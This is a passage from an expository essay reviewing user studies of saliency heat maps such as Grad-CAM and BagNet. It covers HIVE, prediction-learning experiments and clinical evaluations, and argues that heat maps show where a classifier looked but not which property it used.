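The defence requires a hypothesis that an experiment could refute, which Moshkovitz and colleagues also demand of research on explanations. "The network looks at the head" is too vague to refute, but an experiment could refute "Recolouring the red stripe will lower the flicker score more than recolouring an equal area of the back." The map supplies only the stripe's location. The person reading the map adds the stripe's colour and the comparison with the back, and someone who had thought of the dotted texture would have proposed a different experiment.

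The time saved also depends on whether the map highlights the right regions. Saturation or Grad-CAM's averaging can leave a decisive cell blank, and a user who tests only the five hottest regions will then miss it. Testing those regions also wouldn't reveal the rule about the missing small box, which a user could find only by adding something to the picture.

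## What people conclude from these heat maps

A heat map doesn't show which property the network used or how it combined its evidence, so the viewer has to infer both. Researchers have tested how well people do this with tasks such as naming the class a map represents and predicting a network's next answer. Some of these tasks require no understanding of how the network decides.

### The first studies of Grad-CAM

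In one of two studies with online workers, Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether people can tell maps for different classes apart. The photographs came from PASCAL VOC, and each had exactly two labelled kinds of object, such as a horse and a person. The 43 workers saw maps for 90 combinations of picture and class, and said which of the two classes each map showed. They were right in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM, which gets its fine detail from Guided Backpropagation, and in 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation alone.

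Guessing between two classes would be right 50% of the time, so the Guided Backpropagation maps didn't help and the Guided Grad-CAM maps helped only a little. A worker could succeed by noticing that the map showed the horse but not the person, without knowing why the network responds to horses or judging whether its prediction is right.

In the other study, 54 workers judged which of two networks seemed more reliable. VGG-16 was the better classifier, with a mean average precision (a summary score with a maximum of 100) of 79.09, compared with 69.20 for AlexNet. For each picture, the workers saw the predicted class and one map from each network, then rated VGG-16 against AlexNet from −2 (clearly less reliable) to 2 (clearly more reliable). VGG-16's average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation.

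The workers preferred the better network with both kinds of map, and most of that preference was already present with Guided Backpropagation alone. This is odd, because Guided Backpropagation maps hardly change when a network's weights are scrambled. The workers may have been judging how clean the maps looked, which depends on a network's design as well as on what it has learned. The study compared only one pair of networks, so it can't rule this out.

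Selvaraju and colleagues used only pictures that both networks had classified correctly, so that the predictions couldn't influence the ratings. As a result, no worker saw a wrong prediction, and neither study can show whether the maps help people catch one.

### HIVE: telling right predictions from wrong ones

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested this in *HIVE* (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations) for Grad-CAM, BagNet and two networks that explain their predictions with prototypes. They ran 19 studies with 50 online workers each, most of whom knew little about machine learning. The pictures came from ImageNet and from CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. Kim and colleagues hid the class names to keep people from relying on their own knowledge instead of the maps.

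In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction at a time with its heat map and said how confident they were that it was correct. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The table shows how often they believed the network:

| Method and pictures | Believed when the network was right | Believed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
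| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

Participants believed most of the wrong predictions and were nearly as confident about them as about the correct ones. The average confidence rating was between 2.8 and 3.0 for correct predictions and between 2.7 and 2.8 for wrong ones. If half of a network's predictions were wrong, people who answered this way would correctly judge between 51% and 59% of all its predictions. BagNet's maps helped more with birds, and Grad-CAM's helped more with ImageNet.

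Kim and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias, and conclude that explanations are likely to create trust even when they are incorrect. The study only partly supports this, because it had no group without heat maps to show how often people answer "correct" by default. The researchers left that group out because people who saw neither a map nor a class name would have had no basis for an answer. The maps clearly didn't stop people from believing wrong predictions, but they may not have caused the belief.

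The distinction task, HIVE's main test, makes a general tendency to say yes irrelevant. Participants saw four heat maps of the same picture, each for a different class, and had to choose the map for the correct class. They also had to say which of the four classes the network had predicted. Guessing gives 25% for both questions:

| Method and pictures | Chose the correct class, network right | Chose the correct class, network wrong | Chose the network's answer, network right | Chose the network's answer, network wrong |
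|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 71.2% | 26.4% | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| BagNet, birds | 45.6% | 32.0% | 50.4% | 30.0% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 51.2% | 30.0% | 48.0% | 35.6% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 38.4% | 26.0% | 46.8% | 34.0% |

When the network was wrong, participants found the correct class about as often as they would have by guessing. Only their 32.0% accuracy with BagNet on birds was clearly above chance, judging by the spread of individual scores.

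The distinction task measures whether people can use heat maps to catch errors, so a low score isn't evidence that the maps are unfaithful. When the network misclassified a bird, participants who saw Grad-CAM maps identified the network's answer in 53.6% of cases but the correct species in only 26.4%. The maps evidently contained some information about which species the network favoured. A faithful map can't be expected to do much more, because it has to show the evidence for the network's answer even when that answer is wrong.

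Participants' low accuracy in identifying BagNet's prediction, between 30% and 50%, is more surprising. BagNet predicts the class with the highest total evidence, so they only had to choose the map with the most red and least blue. Kim and colleagues conclude that the maps for a BagNet's leading classes look too similar to people. These classes can have almost the same average over hundreds of patches, and people are poor at averaging colours by eye. Printing the class score beside each map would have given the answer immediately. The exact relationship between a BagNet map and its score is useful to someone who adds up the evidence, but is hard to see in the colours.

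Kim and colleagues repeated the ImageNet studies, this time showing participants the true class name, because some of the pictures contain several objects. Participants' accuracy on correct predictions fell slightly, from 51.2% to 49.2% for Grad-CAM and from 38.4% to 34.8% for BagNet. Kim and colleagues suggest that people who know the class prefer maps that cover the object neatly, which may be a poor guide to the right answer. With 50 participants per study, differences this small could also be due to chance.

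In the agreement studies of Grad-CAM, people's confidence barely correlated with how well the maps located the object. A better score in a box test or the pointing game is therefore no reason to expect people to judge predictions better.

Participants still liked having explanations. Averaged over all the studies, they would prefer a network without explanations only if it was at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. Kim and colleagues asked this after telling participants how they had scored. Learning their scores lowered participants' ratings of how well they understood the method only slightly, from 3.8 to 3.5, where 3 means "fair" and 4 means "good".

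*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for having people rate vague qualities on fine scales, which gives unreliable answers. This objection mainly concerns how HIVE evaluates prototypes. It could also apply to the confidence ratings, but in the distinction task people choose an answer rather than rate one. A bigger problem for the heat map results is that hardly anyone uses a classifier without seeing the name of the class it predicts. Kim and colleagues describe their own set-up as far from real-world use.

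### Checking a prediction with its label in view

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), 320 lay participants had to accept or reject a ResNet-34's predictions. For each prediction, they saw the picture, the predicted class, the network's confidence score, a short definition of the class and three random training pictures of it.

One group saw nothing else. Others also saw a heat map made with either Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small part of the picture that keeps the class score as high as possible. Another group saw maps from a program that marks the most noticeable object in any picture and has no connection to the classifier. The last group saw the picture's nearest neighbours, the three training pictures of the predicted class most similar to it according to the network's features.

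| Additional information | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Map of the most noticeable object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.08% | 57.20% |

Grad-CAM made almost no difference. These pictures were unusually difficult because the network had misclassified two thirds of them. Half of the misclassified pictures had been deliberately altered in ways that were hard to see. Someone who rejected every prediction would have scored about 67%, better than any group did on the dogs.

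Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on an ordinary mix of ImageNet pictures without tampering. Participants who had only the label and the confidence score were right 84.79% of the time, and heat maps raised this to as much as 88.77%. A rule that accepts every prediction with at least 55% confidence scored 80.79%.

This apparent benefit may have little to do with the network's reasoning. All three kinds of heat map beat the simple rule by roughly 6 to 8 points, including the maps that had no connection to the classifier. Across the whole ImageNet study, the differences between the three kinds were not statistically significant. People may have benefited simply because the maps drew their attention to the right object, for instance in a cluttered photograph.

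On an ordinary mix of dog pictures, participants shown heat maps scored below the simple rule's 81.14%, while those shown nearest neighbours scored slightly above it, at 82.88%. Few people can tell similar breeds apart, though most can recognise an object such as a cauldron.

Neighbours are often more useful than heat maps, and one bee-eater that the network called a lorikeet suggests why. A heat map that marks the bird would fit either species, and Nguyen and colleagues found that heat maps often highlighted the main object whether or not the prediction was correct. The neighbours are lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater doesn't have, so a participant can see that the label is wrong.

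However, the neighbours mostly help people to classify the picture for themselves. They don't show whether the network used the blue and orange pattern, so the better results don't mean that they explain its reasoning better. On the tampered dog pictures, both heat maps and neighbours tended to make people accept wrong labels. The neighbours did this because they often showed a breed that was nearly identical to the correct one. The confidence score alone worked best on these pictures.

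Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.00% of the time, and the six who used neighbours were right 76.67% of the time. The groups are too small for a firm comparison, but the results don't suggest that knowing how Grad-CAM works makes its maps more useful for this task.

### Learning to predict the network

Someone who wants to know how a network reasons needs a different test. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) measured whether heat maps help people learn a network's rule well enough to predict its answers, including the wrong ones.

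The study had 1,150 participants and three rounds. In each round, participants saw five pictures with the network's answers and, in most groups, a heat map for each. They then predicted the network's answers for seven new pictures without maps, so they couldn't read the answers off the maps. A participant who finds the maps convincing but learns the wrong rule gets a low score.

There were three tasks, each with two classes:

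- **Huskies and wolves.** The researchers had trained the network on a biased set of pictures, so it relied on the background, such as snow or grass.
- **Leaves.** The network had to distinguish two plant families whose leaves have similar shapes, so people had to look for details such as the veins or the edge of the leaf.
- **Foxes.** The network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of its answers in the test were wrong.

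For each method, Colin and colleagues divided people's accuracy with heat maps by the accuracy of the group without them, taking all three rounds into account. A result above 1 means that the maps helped:

| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the last round, no maps | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Accuracy in the last round, Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| Usefulness of Grad-CAM, all rounds | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

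Grad-CAM was the most useful of six methods for huskies and wolves. For the leaves, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were significantly better than no map, but Grad-CAM was not. None of the six helped with the foxes. A control group saw maps that highlighted visually striking areas and did not depend on the network. Their results were 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94, so seeing just any heat map was not enough to help.

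Colin and colleagues tested three possible reasons why the maps helped in some tasks and not in others. One was faithfulness, measured with a deletion test. The maps for the foxes were no less faithful than the others, and methods with better deletion scores were, if anything, slightly less useful. Another was complexity, measured by how well a map compresses as an image file, which didn't explain the failure with the foxes either.

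The third possibility was that the highlighted parts of the two classes look alike. Software that estimates how similar two pictures look to people gave the foxes high similarity scores, and the higher the similarity, the less useful the maps were. If the maps mark snow for one class and grass for the other, the location is nearly enough to work out the rule, but if they mark the heads of both foxes, a participant still has to find out which property of the head matters, such as ear shape or muzzle colour.

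The evidence for this explanation is still limited, because the correlation depends largely on differences between three tasks. The tasks also differed in other ways, including the network used and how much people already knew about the subject. But the result is what one would expect if heat maps show which part of an image mattered to the model without showing which property of that part mattered.

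### Clinicians and the missing reason

A radiologist who sees a heat map over a lung has the same problem as the participants with the foxes, but can think of many more possible reasons why the network used that area. In 2021, the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued that clinicians fill in the missing reason themselves. If a network predicts pneumonia and the heat map marks the lower right lung, a radiologist who notices a faint shadow there may conclude that the network detected it too. But the network might have responded to a tube or to the way the hospital processes its scans. The mistake is easier for radiologists to make because they know a good medical reason to look there.

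Ghassemi also worries that people see explainable AI as more trustworthy even when it is less accurate, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians might mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause. Babic and colleagues, quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, say such explanations produce "ersatz understanding", the false impression of understanding a network better.

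Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that some clinics already use heat maps for quality assurance. One of the researchers who compared heat maps with radiologists' outlines says in the article that the maps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual decisions.

Not everyone concludes that clinicians would be better off without explanations. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, accept some of the concerns as valid but defend the use of explanation methods, and argue that the debate should consider how clinical applications in particular work. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* gives a more specific reply, comparing explanations to idealised scientific models. The ideal gas law leaves out almost everything about real molecules,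 yet it helps people understand gases.

The comparison is fair in that any explanation of a large network has to leave things out, but the gas law is useful because it predicts how gases behave. Colin and colleagues tested whether heat maps likewise help people predict a model's behavior, and found that they did for the wolves but not for the foxes. Whether the simplification is acceptable therefore depends on the task, and judging that in medicine requires studies with clinicians.

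*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, found that heat maps and similar methods were the most common type of explanation, used in 72.5% of the studies it covered. Clinicians usually rated them well. Participants in one 97-person study rated Grad-CAM highly for trust and ease of understanding. More rigorous studies were less favourable. In one, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map, so most of the improvement came from the prediction. When the explanations led the surgeons to change a decision, 31% of the changes were wrong.

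*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a clearer gain. The average balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations added. Of the 76, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The explanations were meant to resemble a dermatologist's, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary heat map would have the same effect.

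Clinicians can also use highlighted regions to doubt a prediction, as defenders of explanations hope. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians tried to recognise genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. When the AI was wrong, seeing its prediction lowered their confidence by an average of 0.056 points, or 0.154 if they also saw the regions it had used. When it was right, their confidence rose by 0.296 without the regions and 0.409 with them. Adding the regions therefore moved confidence in the right direction in both cases, unlike the misplaced confidence in HIVE, but the uncertainty was so large that both differences may be due to chance.

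Experts are sometimes skeptical of heat maps rather than too trusting. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion*, a 2025 paper on diagnosing distal myopathy, a muscle disease, seven radiologists assessed heat maps and complained of "very broad and generic" highlights. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust. These findings come from ratings and interviews, so they don't show whether the maps would improve or worsen the radiologists' diagnoses.

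Even a heat map's colours can affect what people conclude from it. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a test of CAM maps for spinal fractures with 16 medical professionals, including surgeons and radiologists. Traditional colour schemes consistently led to higher diagnostic accuracy and more confidence. Changing the colours adds no information about the network, so some of the benefit or harm of a heat map comes from its visual design.

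Accuracy, confidence and trust are only indirect evidence about Ghassemi's argument. A direct test would be to ask clinicians which property they think the network used, and then change that property in the scan. If a radiologist names the shadow in the lung, but removing it barely affects the pneumonia score, the radiologist was wrong about what the network used.
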